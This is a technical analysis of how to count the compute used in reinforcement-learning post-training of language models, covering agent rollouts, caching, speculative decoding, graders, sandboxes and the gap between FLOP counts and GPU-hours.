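Suppose a rollout has 50 turns, and in each one the model reads 1,500 tokens of tool output and then writes 500 tokens. It writes 25,000 tokens in all. With a cache, it processes 100,000 tokens. Without one, it reprocesses the earlier turns each time, so it processes 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last, for a total of 2.55 million.

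The trainer has to process the tool output as well. It normally excludes those tokens from the training objective because the policy did not generate them, but this saves almost no arithmetic. The tokens the policy generates afterward attend to the tool output, so the forward pass has to include it, and the backward pass has to run through it to compute the full gradient. The update therefore takes about 6N FLOP for each of the 100,000 tokens.

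The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model of width 6,000. The middle column leaves out attention.

| What the count includes | Weights only | With standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens alone | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| All tokens, with a cache | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| All tokens, without a cache | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

For the realistic case (the middle row, with attention), applying 8N to the written tokens gives about a tenth of the actual arithmetic. Losing the cache multiplies the figure in that row by six. These figures cover only the policy, not the computers that run the tools.

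In some models, N differs between reading tokens (prefill) and generating them (decoding). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decoding, because most prefill tokens can skip much of the second half of the network. With a cache, generating the example rollout on this model would take 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, excluding attention. Using N = 16 billion for every token would give 3.2 × 10¹⁵.

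### How long agent rollouts are

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about storage, has the best public figures from a large developer. It presents three sets of 500 rollouts from DeepSeek's own RL training of agents, each with a different length limit. The last column below is estimated by multiplying the number of turns by the average context.

| Length limit | Turns | Tokens added per turn | Tokens written per turn | Total tokens | Average context | Processed without a cache |
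|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 60 | 608 | 148 | 28,639 | 17,183 | about 1.0 million |
| 48K | 106 | 474 | 172 | 42,607 | 25,120 | about 2.7 million |
| 64K | 157 | 429 | 176 | 55,958 | 32,721 | about 5.1 million |

The turns are shorter than in the worked example, but there can be three times as many. The model wrote roughly 20% to 30% of the new tokens in an average turn. With the 64K limit, 98.7% of the context at each turn was already in the cache, and without the cache the model would have processed about 90 times as many tokens. Multiplying the average number of turns (157) by the average turn length (605 tokens) gives about 95,000 tokens, well over the reported total, presumably because rollouts with many turns had shorter ones. Estimating a run's tokens this way may overshoot by a wide margin.

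Rollouts also change during training. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained several open models on coding tasks for *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. In a run with GLM-5, the average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, and responses in each turn also got longer. In another run, 3% to 8% of rollouts hit a limit of 128,000 tokens. For a third run, they report 12 tool calls per rollout and 12,000 tokens per turn, with a limit of 32,000 tokens for the whole sequence. These figures are consistent only if the 12,000 tokens cover the whole rollout or the software removes old reasoning from the context between turns.

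People often confuse different meanings of "length". In *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains software agents, generation length counts only the tokens the model wrote, while the truncation rate depends on all tokens, including tool output. Two runs with the same generation length can therefore use quite different amounts of compute.

Figures from ordinary use of agents are easier to find, and some are larger. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports averages of 12 to 62 turns for most combinations of model and task, with mean contexts of 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens combined on each task in one of its test suites. If that total counts the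 context again at every turn, the number of distinct tokens was far smaller. In the 50-turn example, counting this way turns 100,000 distinct tokens into 2.55 million.

An outsider can do this conversion where transcripts are public. *TurnCost* (2026) rebuilds the context of each turn from the message history and works out which tokens a cache would have covered. In its coding transcripts, the median tool output was under 300 tokens, and only about 1% of outputs were very large.

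### Work that the software repeats

RL systems still repeat some computation that a perfect cache would avoid. For example, the rollouts in a GRPO group share a prompt. The generation software may process that prompt only once, but *Prefix Grouper* (2025) points out that ordinary training code encodes it again for every rollout.

Trainers can avoid this, but not with the read-only cache that generation uses, because in training the answers send gradients back into the prompt's keys and values. *PrefixFlow* (2026) describes a trainer that makes one forward and one backward pass over the prompt and combines the gradients from all the answers. It lists tasks, such as questions about videos or retrieved documents, in which the prompt's median share of a rollout ranges from 75.8% to 98.0%. With 16 answers per prompt, sharing the prompt would cut the tokens in the update by a factor of about 3.5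 at the lower share and 12 at the higher one. Attention has to be counted separately. Each answer still has to attend to the prompt, so the saving there is smaller than if the prompt were removed, as the formula in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) shows.

Editing the context also invalidates the cache from the first changed token onward. *ContextPilot* (2026) trains a model to manage its own context on search tasks. The model's input stays at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per turn, while a comparable model's input climbs to about 30,000. The shorter input reduces attention compute, but whenever the model removes something from the middle, the software has to process everything after that point again.

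The weights may change during a rollout. In *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), the generators receive new weights while they are still writing, so the cache then holds keys and values from the old weights. Recomputing it means another prefill of the text so far. If the weights change 10 times at even intervals, recomputing adds an average of five forward passes per token, or 10N, and raises the count from 8N to 18N. Piché and colleagues keep the stale cache instead, which adds no compute. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, output from the stale cache was only slightly further from what the newest weights would have produced than output from a recomputed cache. Those rollouts had at most 2,048 tokens, so the result may not carry over to long agent tasks. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports keeping the cache after each update.

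Interruptions can also cause repeated prefill. Chen and colleagues found that slime, an open-source RL framework, deleted the caches of paused rollouts, so each one began with a large prefill when it resumed. DeepSeek's system for V4 saves the cache when a more urgent job takes over the chips, and repeats the prefill only after a hardware failure. A count of generated or trained tokens doesn't include any of this repeated work.

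### Draft tokens that the policy rejects

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up rollouts, also adds hidden arithmetic. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single forward pass. The policy keeps the tokens before the first one that fails a probabilistic test, then supplies the next token itself. The test ensures that the text has the same probability distribution as if the policy had generated it alone.

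With k draft tokens, the policy processes k + 1 positions per cycle. It adds between 1 and k + 1 tokens to the text each time (*GrowMTP*, 2026). The average number added is the acceptance length. Dividing k + 1 by the acceptance length gives the number of positions the policy processes for each token it keeps.

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance lengths measured while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures and exclude the draft model's arithmetic.

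| Draft tokens | Acceptance length | Generation speed | Generation FLOP per token | Total with the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00× | 2N | 8N |
| 3 | 2.77 | 1.53× | 2.9N | 8.9N |
| 5 | 3.23 | 0.84× | 3.7N | 9.7N |
| 7 | 3.48 | 0.71× | 4.6N | 10.6N |

Three-token drafts made generation 1.5 times as fast but increased its arithmetic by 44%. Longer drafts gave a smaller speedup and needed more arithmetic. When Iso and colleagues started from the base version of the model, the policy accepted more of the drafts, and three-token drafts increased generation arithmetic by only about 20%.

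Old rollouts can serve as drafts too. *SPEC-RL* (2025) takes the policy's previous answer to the same problem, keeps the part that still passes the test, and has the policy write the rest. Checking a token takes the same 2N FLOP as writing one, so the method saves time but doesn't reduce the FLOP count. If the policy checks an old answer of 10,000 tokens, keeps the first 4,000 and writes 6,000 new ones, it processes 16,000 tokens to produce 10,000.

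Correcting for rejected drafts requires the acceptance length over the whole run, and that length can drift as the policy changes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that acceptance kept improving in its large runs because the draft model was trained alongside the policy. Such reports are unusual, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found that papers give acceptance as a single average and never plot it against training progress.

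## How much do graders, reference models and environments add?

The 8N rule covers only the policy, but an RL step usually involves other models and programs. The supplementary information to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes a system with four modules. The rollout module generates answers. The inference module runs the reward model and the reference model for one forward pass each over the finished answers. The rule-based reward module runs code, matches answers and checks formats. The training module then updates the policy, along with the value model if the algorithm uses one.

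The compute an extra model adds depends on its size, how many tokens it reads and writes, and whether it is also being trained. In the table, N is the number of active parameters in the policy, and M is the number in the extra model. The last column gives the FLOP for one 10,000-token rollout from the 30-billion-parameter policy, excluding attention.

| Part | Work | Rule | Example rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
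| Policy | Writes the rollout and learns from it | 8N per token | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reference model | One forward pass | 2N per token | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Value model, same size as the policy | Forward pass to predict, then an update | 8M per token | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reward model, same size as the policy | One forward pass | 2M per token read | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Judge with 100 billion active parameters | Reads the rollout and writes 1,000 tokens | 2M per token read or written | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
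| Rule-based verifier or code sandbox | Runs on ordinary processors | About 0 | About 0 |
| Simulated user, same size as the policy | Reads and writes its side of a 10,000-token conversation | 2M per token | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |

### Reference and value models

The reference model's forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token, a quarter of the 8N that the policy uses for generation and updates. Whether a published figure includes this pass can depend on what the training software records. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its FLOP totals from the utilisation that verl, an open-source RL framework, reports for policy updates. At the time, verl reported no such figure for generation or the reference pass, so the paper's totals omit both, which together account for 4N of the 10N FLOP per token.

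PPO's value model takes more compute than a frozen model of the same size because it is also trained. Its predictions take 2M FLOP per token and its update takes 6M, where M is its number of parameters, so a value model as large as the policy takes as much arithmetic as the policy's generation and update together. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses the same accounting and checks it against measured times for models of 4 billion parameters. In the median step, the policy's update took 160 seconds and the value model's took 151. The value model's predictions and update together took 189 of the step's 582 seconds.

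Developers can shrink this term because the value model doesn't have to be as large as the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), one small value model did worse than a full-size one, but a pair with 1.7 billion parameters each successfully guided a 14-billion-parameter policy. The pair adds 24% to the policy's arithmetic by the 8M rule, compared with 100% for a full-size value model.

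Some developers still use full-size value models, which often need training before the main run starts. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, first warms up its value model for one pass through the task set. The policy also trains during the warm-up, but the developers keep only the value model. Each warm-up token may therefore take about 16N FLOP, and a count based on the released policy's training steps would miss all of it.

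A value model can nevertheless reduce a run's total compute if it lets the policy learn from fewer rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on terminal tasks with a 4-billion-parameter policy. PPO with 128 rollouts per step matched GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's value model had first been trained on 16,000 rollouts, and the run itself used 25,600. If the 91 hours exclude this earlier training, adding it at the same GPU time per rollout would give about 148, still less than half of GRPO's figure. With large batches of 2,048 rollouts per step, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. The terminal-task results come from one training run per setting, so the exact savings are uncertain.

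### Reward models

A conventional reward model reads a rollout and outputs a single number. It generates no text, so it needs only 2M FLOP for each token it reads, and it may read far fewer tokens than the policy generated. DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary after the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response. If a 10,000-token rollout ends in a 500-token summary, scoring it for helpfulness takes a twentieth of the compute needed to score it for safety.

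Training these reward models took little compute relative to the project. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 single responses, each in one pass with a limit of 8,192 tokens per text. The helpfulness model had R1's architecture, with 37 billion active parameters. If the safety model was the same size and every text reached the limit, 6MD gives 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for both. This upper bound is about 0.01% of V3's pretraining compute.

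Labeling the preference pairs also took compute, which a count of only the reward model's gradient updates would miss. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek discarded pairs with no clear winner, so the 66,000 it kept required at least 264,000 judgments. DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two in the pair. If each judgment involved reading and writing 4,000 tokens, the labels took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or more if DeepSeek discarded many pairs.

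### Judges that write before they score

A judge, or generative reward model, is a language model that usually reasons about a rollout in writing before scoring it. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* found that generative reward models could be about five times slower than reward models that output only a number, even in fairly controlled comparisons.

In the first table's example, the judge has 100 billion active parameters. It reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, which takes 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 11,000 = 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The policy itself used 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so grading nearly doubles the total. This increase depends heavily on what the judge reads and how often. The next table keeps the same policy and judge and changes only the grading procedure. Its figures exclude the prompt and the judge's instructions.

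| Grading procedure | Tokens the judge processes per rollout | FLOP | Relative to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a 500-token final answer, writes 1,000 tokens | 1,500 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 13% |
| Reads the whole rollout, writes 1,000 tokens | 11,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 92% |
| Votes five times, with the rollout cached | 15,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 125% |
| Votes five times, without a cache | 55,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 458% |
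| Compares all pairs in a group of 16, final answers only | 15,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 125% |
| Compares all pairs in a group of 16, whole rollouts | 157,500 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,313% |

Comparing every pair of rollouts takes a lot of compute because a group of 16 contains 120 pairs, with each rollout appearing in 15 of them. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports making all of these pairwise comparisons for each prompt in its human-preference stage. The judge reasons about both answers, scores each one and then ranks them.

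Judges can be larger or smaller than the policies they grade. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of policy and judge on a cluster of 128 Nvidia H20 chips, with limits of 2,000 tokens for the prompt, 15,000 for the policy's answer and 20,000 for the judge's output. The last column below is calculated from those limits, using 8N per token for the policy's answer and 2M per token for everything the judge reads or writes.

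| Policy | Judge | Judge's active parameters | Grading FLOP relative to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GLM-Z1-9B | 9 billion | 370% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 9% |

These percentages would change with actual lengths, but they vary too widely for a standard grading allowance to suit all four. A mixture-of-experts judge adds little arithmetic to a run with a large conventional policy, even when the judge generates more tokens than the policy.

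Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, by contrast, was trained with a judge larger than its policy. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) calls the policy 30B-A3B, meaning it has about 3 billion active parameters. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the judge started from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion. The judge uses 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to read one token, while the policy uses 2.4 × 10¹⁰ to write a token and learn from it. The judge's share of the whole project's compute is smaller than this suggests, because Nemotron 3 also trained on mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers.

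Zhao, Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with generative rewards. R1 only partly fits this description. DeepSeek had V3 write judgments to make preference pairs and select fine-tuning examples, but the reward models in R1's RL stage output numbers directly.

Many recent judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the judge considers one criterion at a time and writes a single token. The score comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Almost all the judge's compute therefore goes to reading its input. For ten criteria and a 10,000-token rollout, the judge would process over 100,000 tokens if it reread the rollout for each criterion, but only a little over 10,000 if it cached the rollout. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reduces the reading by putting three criteria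 in each request and caching the conversation that comes before them.

Some graders also score a rollout in parts. *RubricEM* (2026) trains research agents that work in four stages (planning, research, review and answer), and its judge scores each stage separately. For agents that use a computer screen, the judge may have to process a long series of screenshots as well as text.

Grading can take up a third of a run's GPUs. Each GRPO run in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used three GPUs, two for the policy and one for the judge. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a single cluster of up to about 1,000 GPUs that ran the trainers, generators, environments and judges, so GPU-hours for the whole cluster would include grading. The 1,415 node-hours (about 11,300 H100 GPU-hours) in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cover only policy training. Its judges ran elsewhere, through commercial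 services or on local machines.

### Verifiers and sandboxes

A rule-based verifier may only have to compare two numbers, which takes almost no computation. Running a program against test cases takes longer but usually happens on CPUs. According to DeepSeek's supplementary information, R1's rule-based rewards needed no GPU memory but tended to be slow, so the system computed them while other modules were running.

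Making a verifier can take more model compute than running it. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that did not publish their tests. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated test cases, then ran known correct and incorrect solutions on those cases to decide which to keep.

Formal mathematics is a less clear case. *JURY-RL* (2026) grades answers using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Early in training, a step took about 300 seconds, including 200 for verification. With a language model as judge, a whole step took 180 seconds. Lean can check a finished proof without a language model, but writing the proof may require one. The paper reports token use for its verifier, so some of the 200 seconds was probably model inference, which belongs in the FLOP count.

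Agents need a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run commands without affecting anything else. *LEGO-RL* (2026) starts one for every attempt at a coding task. Setting up the sandbox and checking the result took little of the total time on average, although a few cases took much longer. The sandbox also has to stay available while the agent works. Most environments run on servers without GPUs, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

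A run can need many of these servers. Nemotron 3 Super's software-engineering tasks required hundreds of sandboxes at once, and Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say Moonshot's infrastructure for its Kimi models can run more than 10,000. If each of the example run's 4.1 million rollouts kept a four-core sandbox open for half an hour, the run would use 8.2 million core-hours. Accelerator FLOP and GPU-hours would not include this processor time. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* leaves out sandbox processor time for its terminal agents, and notes that the amount it would add to each run is roughly proportional to the number of rollouts per step.

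Building environments also takes money and compute. Kourabi and Patel report that developers often pay about $20,000 for a working replica of a website, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 replicas would cost $6 million. They also report that SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. A language model read each project's files and wrote the installation instructions, which took inference compute before any policy attempted a task.

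### Simulated users and model-run environments

In some tasks, another language model plays the part of a customer or a colleague. With a cache, this simulated user processes each token of the conversation once, which takes 2M FLOP per token if it has M parameters. It isn't trained. If it is the same size as the policy, it adds a quarter to the 8N total. It adds less if its input leaves out the policy's private reasoning, and more if it generates private reasoning of its own.

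A model can also generate an environment's responses, for example by writing what a command would have printed. The 50-turn agent rollout in the previous section had 75,000 tokens of tool output and 25,000 tokens written by the policy. The policy uses 8N × 100,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for generation and training. If a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote the tool output, it would also have to read the policy's commands, so it would process all 100,000 tokens and use 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Replacing the sandbox with this model would therefore raise the rollout's FLOP by 83%.

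Patel and AJ reported in 2025 that developers were investing in AI world models, which simulate an environment, partly because connecting many kinds of real software is difficult. They also expected some future environments to run on GPUs with graphics hardware, which most AI accelerators lack. Rendering a scene uses accelerator time, but the FLOP formulas for language models don't apply to it. These examples don't show how common such environments are in practice.

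### Allocating the cost of a shared grader

Running a grader on a policy's rollouts is part of that policy's RL run, because it is done only to provide scores for the run and uses more compute with every rollout. Training the grader is harder to allocate, because a developer can train it once and use it for many policies. An analyst can count the training compute in full for each policy, divide it among the policies or leave it out.

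The example run took 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 8N rule. Grading all 4.1 million rollouts with the 100-billion-parameter judge raises the total to 1.88 × 10²² FLOP. If training the judge took another 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and the developer used it for six policies, counting all of that training would bring this run's total to 2.18 × 10²², and counting a one-sixth share would bring it to 1.93 × 10²². How much of the judge's training is counted changes the total by at most 16%, whereas leaving out both its training and its inference would cut the total by about half.

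The argument for counting a grader's training compute in full is that the policy could not have learned what it did without the grader. The total then covers what someone starting from nothing would need, and a developer can't lower it by moving compute from the policy to a separate model. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) follows this rule and counts the training of its critic before RL as well as rollouts and later updates. The drawback is that adding up several models' totals counts a shared grader more than once. In the example, the sum for the six policies would include the judge's training six times and overstate the compute used by 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

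Dividing the grader's compute among the policies that use it avoids this double counting and accounts for reuse. Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas similarly, as something developers buy once and reuse for later models. But each model's share shrinks whenever another policy uses the grader, so the compute attributed to a finished model would keep falling after its release. An equal split may also be unfair if one policy needed a million scores and another ten million. Dividing in proportion to tokens graded would fix that, but would require records that developers rarely publish.

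One argument for leaving out grader training is that a compute total should describe the model itself, and graders are tools, like the software that runs the tests. This argument is strongest when the grader is a general-purpose model that already existed. DeepSeek used V3 as a judge while developing R1, which was built on V3's base model, so adding V3's full training compute for the judge would count the same pretraining twice. Leaving out the grader is also reasonable in an experiment where every method uses the same one.

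The argument is weaker when a developer trains the grader for a particular job. Zhao, Li and colleagues point out that rubric-based graders are often specific to one RL run, because their criteria depend on the task and may change often. Some graders also go through substantial RL. Nemotron 3 Nano's judge was trained with GRPO in batches of 128 prompts, with eight generations each. By the 8N rule, each token of that training took about seven times as much compute as a token in the policy's RL, because the judge had about seven times as many active parameters. Training a grader can also require other graders. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses auxiliary models to write rubrics and check critiques while it trains a generative reward model. Its published timings include those models, but exclude the preparation of one of them and a teacher model's annotations.

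Compute totals often leave out grader training without any explicit decision to exclude it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* found that many papers give only the data size, the hardware or the cost of post-training as a whole. In one of the exceptions it lists, training the reward model took 28 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's cost table for R1 lists R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of fine-tuning data, but not the training of the reward models. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue in a joint article that such omissions make compute a poorer guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's own estimates include pretraining and post-training but exclude supporting uses of compute such as generating synthetic data.

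*Unlocking the Critic* freezes a trained value model and uses it both to predict rewards and to supply them, so the value model needs no further updates. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours, 107 fewer than the 388 for ordinary PPO. Preparing the value model had taken 939 GPU-hours, including validation. If all of those hours are counted toward the new method, it takes nine runs to save more than the preparation used. But the same preparation also produced the starting policy for both methods. If the hours are counted equally toward both, the new method saves compute from the first run.

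Outsiders usually lack the information to divide a judge model's training compute among the projects that use it. For example, Nemotron-Cascade 2's judge has the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano's, and Nvidia trained it with a similar method. The published descriptions are consistent with either one shared judge or two trained separately. If the projects shared a judge, its training compute should be divided between them, but if Nvidia trained it twice, each project should count its own training run.

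## Why do operation counts and GPU-hours disagree?

Generating a rollout takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, by the counts above, but usually takes much longer. Weingram, Zhang and colleagues timed each part of a GRPO step in *HPC-R1* (2025), pages of which Bhatele reproduces in the lecture slides *Compound AI systems*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems, using 64 Nvidia A100 chips of a research supercomputer. The middle column below comes from applying the usual FLOP rules to their run.

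| Part of the step | FLOP per token | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2N | 464 s |
| Recomputing the policy's probabilities | 2N | 34 s |
| Reference model's forward pass | 2N | 36 s |
| Policy update | 6N | 135 s |
| Rewards, drift penalty and advantages | About 0 | Under 3 s |
| Saving a checkpoint | 0 | 104 s |

Generation accounted for a sixth of the arithmetic but 60% of the time, or 69% excluding the time spent on the checkpoint, which the software saves only at intervals. In the first two rows, the same model processed the same tokens with about the same number of operations, but generating the tokens took almost 14 times as long as reading them back. The faster stages were also inefficient, because communication between chips took up most of the time in the update and both probability passes, and almost none of it overlapped with computation.

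### Memory speed limits decoding

A chip has to read a model's weights from memory before it can multiply anything by them. In decoding, each pass through the model produces only one token per rollout, so the chip reads all the weights to do very little arithmetic. Decoding many rollouts together lets the chip do more arithmetic each time it reads the weights, because it uses them for every rollout in the batch.

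At 16 bits, a weight takes up 2 bytes, and each rollout needs 2 FLOP from it per token. Nvidia's H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second and perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. For a conventional model with N parameters and B rollouts decoded together, one pass therefore takes at least

- 2N / (3.35 × 10¹²) seconds to read the weights, and
- 2NB / (9.89 × 10¹⁴) seconds for the arithmetic.

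The two times are equal when B = 989/3.35 ≈ 295. Below that number, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time, so utilisation cannot exceed B/295. This limit is 11% with 32 rollouts and 0.3% with one. Splitting the model across several chips doesn't change the limit, since memory speed and arithmetic speed increase in proportion. Prefill and training largely avoid it because thousands of tokens share each reading of the weights.

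Below the crossover, extra rollouts add almost no GPU time. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Garg and Li, 2025), a talk on RL systems, describes how adding requests to a small batch barely lengthens each pass. Speculative decoding uses the same spare compute capacity to check several draft tokens in little more time than it takes to generate one.

Long answers make large batches less useful because each rollout has its own stored keys and values, which the chip also has to read for every token. For Llama 3 70B, these take up about 0.33 megabytes per token of context, or 3.3 gigabytes at 10,000 tokens. With 32 rollouts of that length, the chips read 105 gigabytes of keys and values on top of 140 gigabytes of weights, and the ceiling falls from 11% to about 6%. Even an unlimited batch would reach only about 14%, because a chip takes seven times as long to read one rollout's keys and values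 as to do the weight arithmetic for its next token.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. A big batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights, but they use only a few experts' weights to process each token. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, the crossover rises 18-fold, to about 5,300 rollouts. *BatchGen* (2026) gives 256 to 1,024 rollouts as the typical batch in RL, and notes that the usual remedy, adding requests, isn't possible with a fixed batch.

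Measured speeds are similarly low. In a separate test of generation with a 70-billion-parameter model, the HPC-R1 study reached at most 4,570 tokens per second on 16 A100s. At 2N FLOP per token, that is about 13% of the chips' peak. Using more chips made generation slower.

### The longest rollout sets the pace

These ceilings are calculated for a full batch. In synchronous RL, where the update waits for every rollout, the batch shrinks as shorter rollouts finish. Suppose a chip generates 32 rollouts together, and 31 stop at 10,000 tokens while one continues to 40,000. The extra 30,000 tokens add 9% to the token count, but generation takes about four times as long, because a pass for one rollout takes nearly as long as a pass for 32. On average, 8.75 rollouts are active, and the utilisation ceiling drops from 11% to 3%.

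A few long answers can take up much of a batch's generation time. Garg and Li's team had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 40 arithmetic problems 32 times each. About 99% of the answers finished within 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80 seconds. *BatchGen* describes traces in which 16 GPUs start with 256 rollouts. The last eight or fewer, each longer than 40,000 tokens, take up 30% to 80% of the generation time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a step in which the first GPU to finish then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

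Developers can shorten the wait, but this sometimes requires more arithmetic. In one run, Chen and colleagues started extra rollouts and stopped the slowest, discarding 60% of those they started. *TAILROLL* (2026) moves unfinished rollouts between machines and stops some early. It cut the time per step by 22% with Qwen3-14B and answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

Several other papers report the share of time spent on generation, and their figures vary widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* measured this share over 60 synchronous steps, once with ordinary production-style answers and once with longer reasoning. *ROSE* (2026) profiled synchronous training of agents.

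| Source | Set-up | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency* | Ordinary answers | 49% |
| *Rollout Efficiency* | Longer reasoning | 58% |
| HPC-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B, 64 A100s | 60% |
| *TAILROLL* | Qwen3-14B, up to 16,000 tokens, before its changes | 62% |
| *BatchGen* | Its general figure for RL | 60–80% |
| *ROSE* | Agent tasks | Over 70% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code model, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
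| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics model, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

Most of these papers present ways to speed up generation, so they probably favour workloads where it is slow. Longer answers usually raise generation's share, but they also lengthen the update, so the length limit alone is a poor basis for estimating the share. In *TAILROLL*'s baseline, doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens tripled the generation time, but generation's share fell from about 66% to 62% because the rest of the step grew proportionally more. *SortedRL* (2026) says that generation can take 70% of resources at a 16,000-token limit, compared with 84% and 91% in *History Rhymes* at the same limit.

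### Generating and training at the same time

A synchronous step runs generation, grading, updating and copying the new weights to the generators in sequence, so their times add up. Asynchronous designs overlap these jobs. One pool of chips generates continuously and puts finished rollouts in a queue, while another takes batches from the queue and trains. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that immediately replaces every finished rollout with a new one, so the generators' batch stays full. As in PipelineRL, the generators receive new weights while rollouts are still in progress.

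The transfers can be large because every copy of the model needs the new weights, which take up 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers Reflection's open-weight model Beam, describes a system in which the generators fetch weights directly from the trainer's memory, pass them on to one another and check them before use.

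Graders and environments can cause delays in either design. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, they exceeded their sandbox provider's account limit, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. They cut the number to 96, which left the generators underused.

When the jobs overlap, the policy may change several times after a rollout is generated and before the trainer uses it. Engineers call this lag staleness and measure it in policy updates. Garg and Li give the example of a rollout that began under one version of the policy and continued under the next two. By the time the trainer used it, its oldest tokens were three updates old and its newest were one update old.

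The trainer can partly correct for staleness by weighting each token according to how much its probability has changed. The corrections become more erratic as the lag grows, and training may become unstable. Many systems therefore limit staleness. If a slow rollout is about to exceed the limit, the trainer has to wait for it, which brings back some of the idle time.

Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a formula for this trade-off. When the generators are slower than the trainer, the average staleness is about

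CM/B + ρ

where C is the number of rollouts in progress, B is the number in a training batch, M is the length of the longest answer in a group relative to the average answer, and ρ is the generators' speed as a fraction of the trainer's. In one test with Qwen3-8B, C was 120, B was 240, M was 1.42 and ρ was 0.63. The formula gives 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34 updates, and the measured value was 1.26. Average answer length does not appear in the formula, because longer answers slow down generation and the supply of training batches equally.

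In that test, the trainer was busy only 63% of the time. Adding generator chips would reduce its idle time but raise staleness. Once the generators are faster than the trainer, finished rollouts pile up, and the system either trains on old ones or throws some away. Dong and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to let the trainer wait. A well-run system may therefore leave some chips idle on purpose, which adds GPU-hours but no FLOP.

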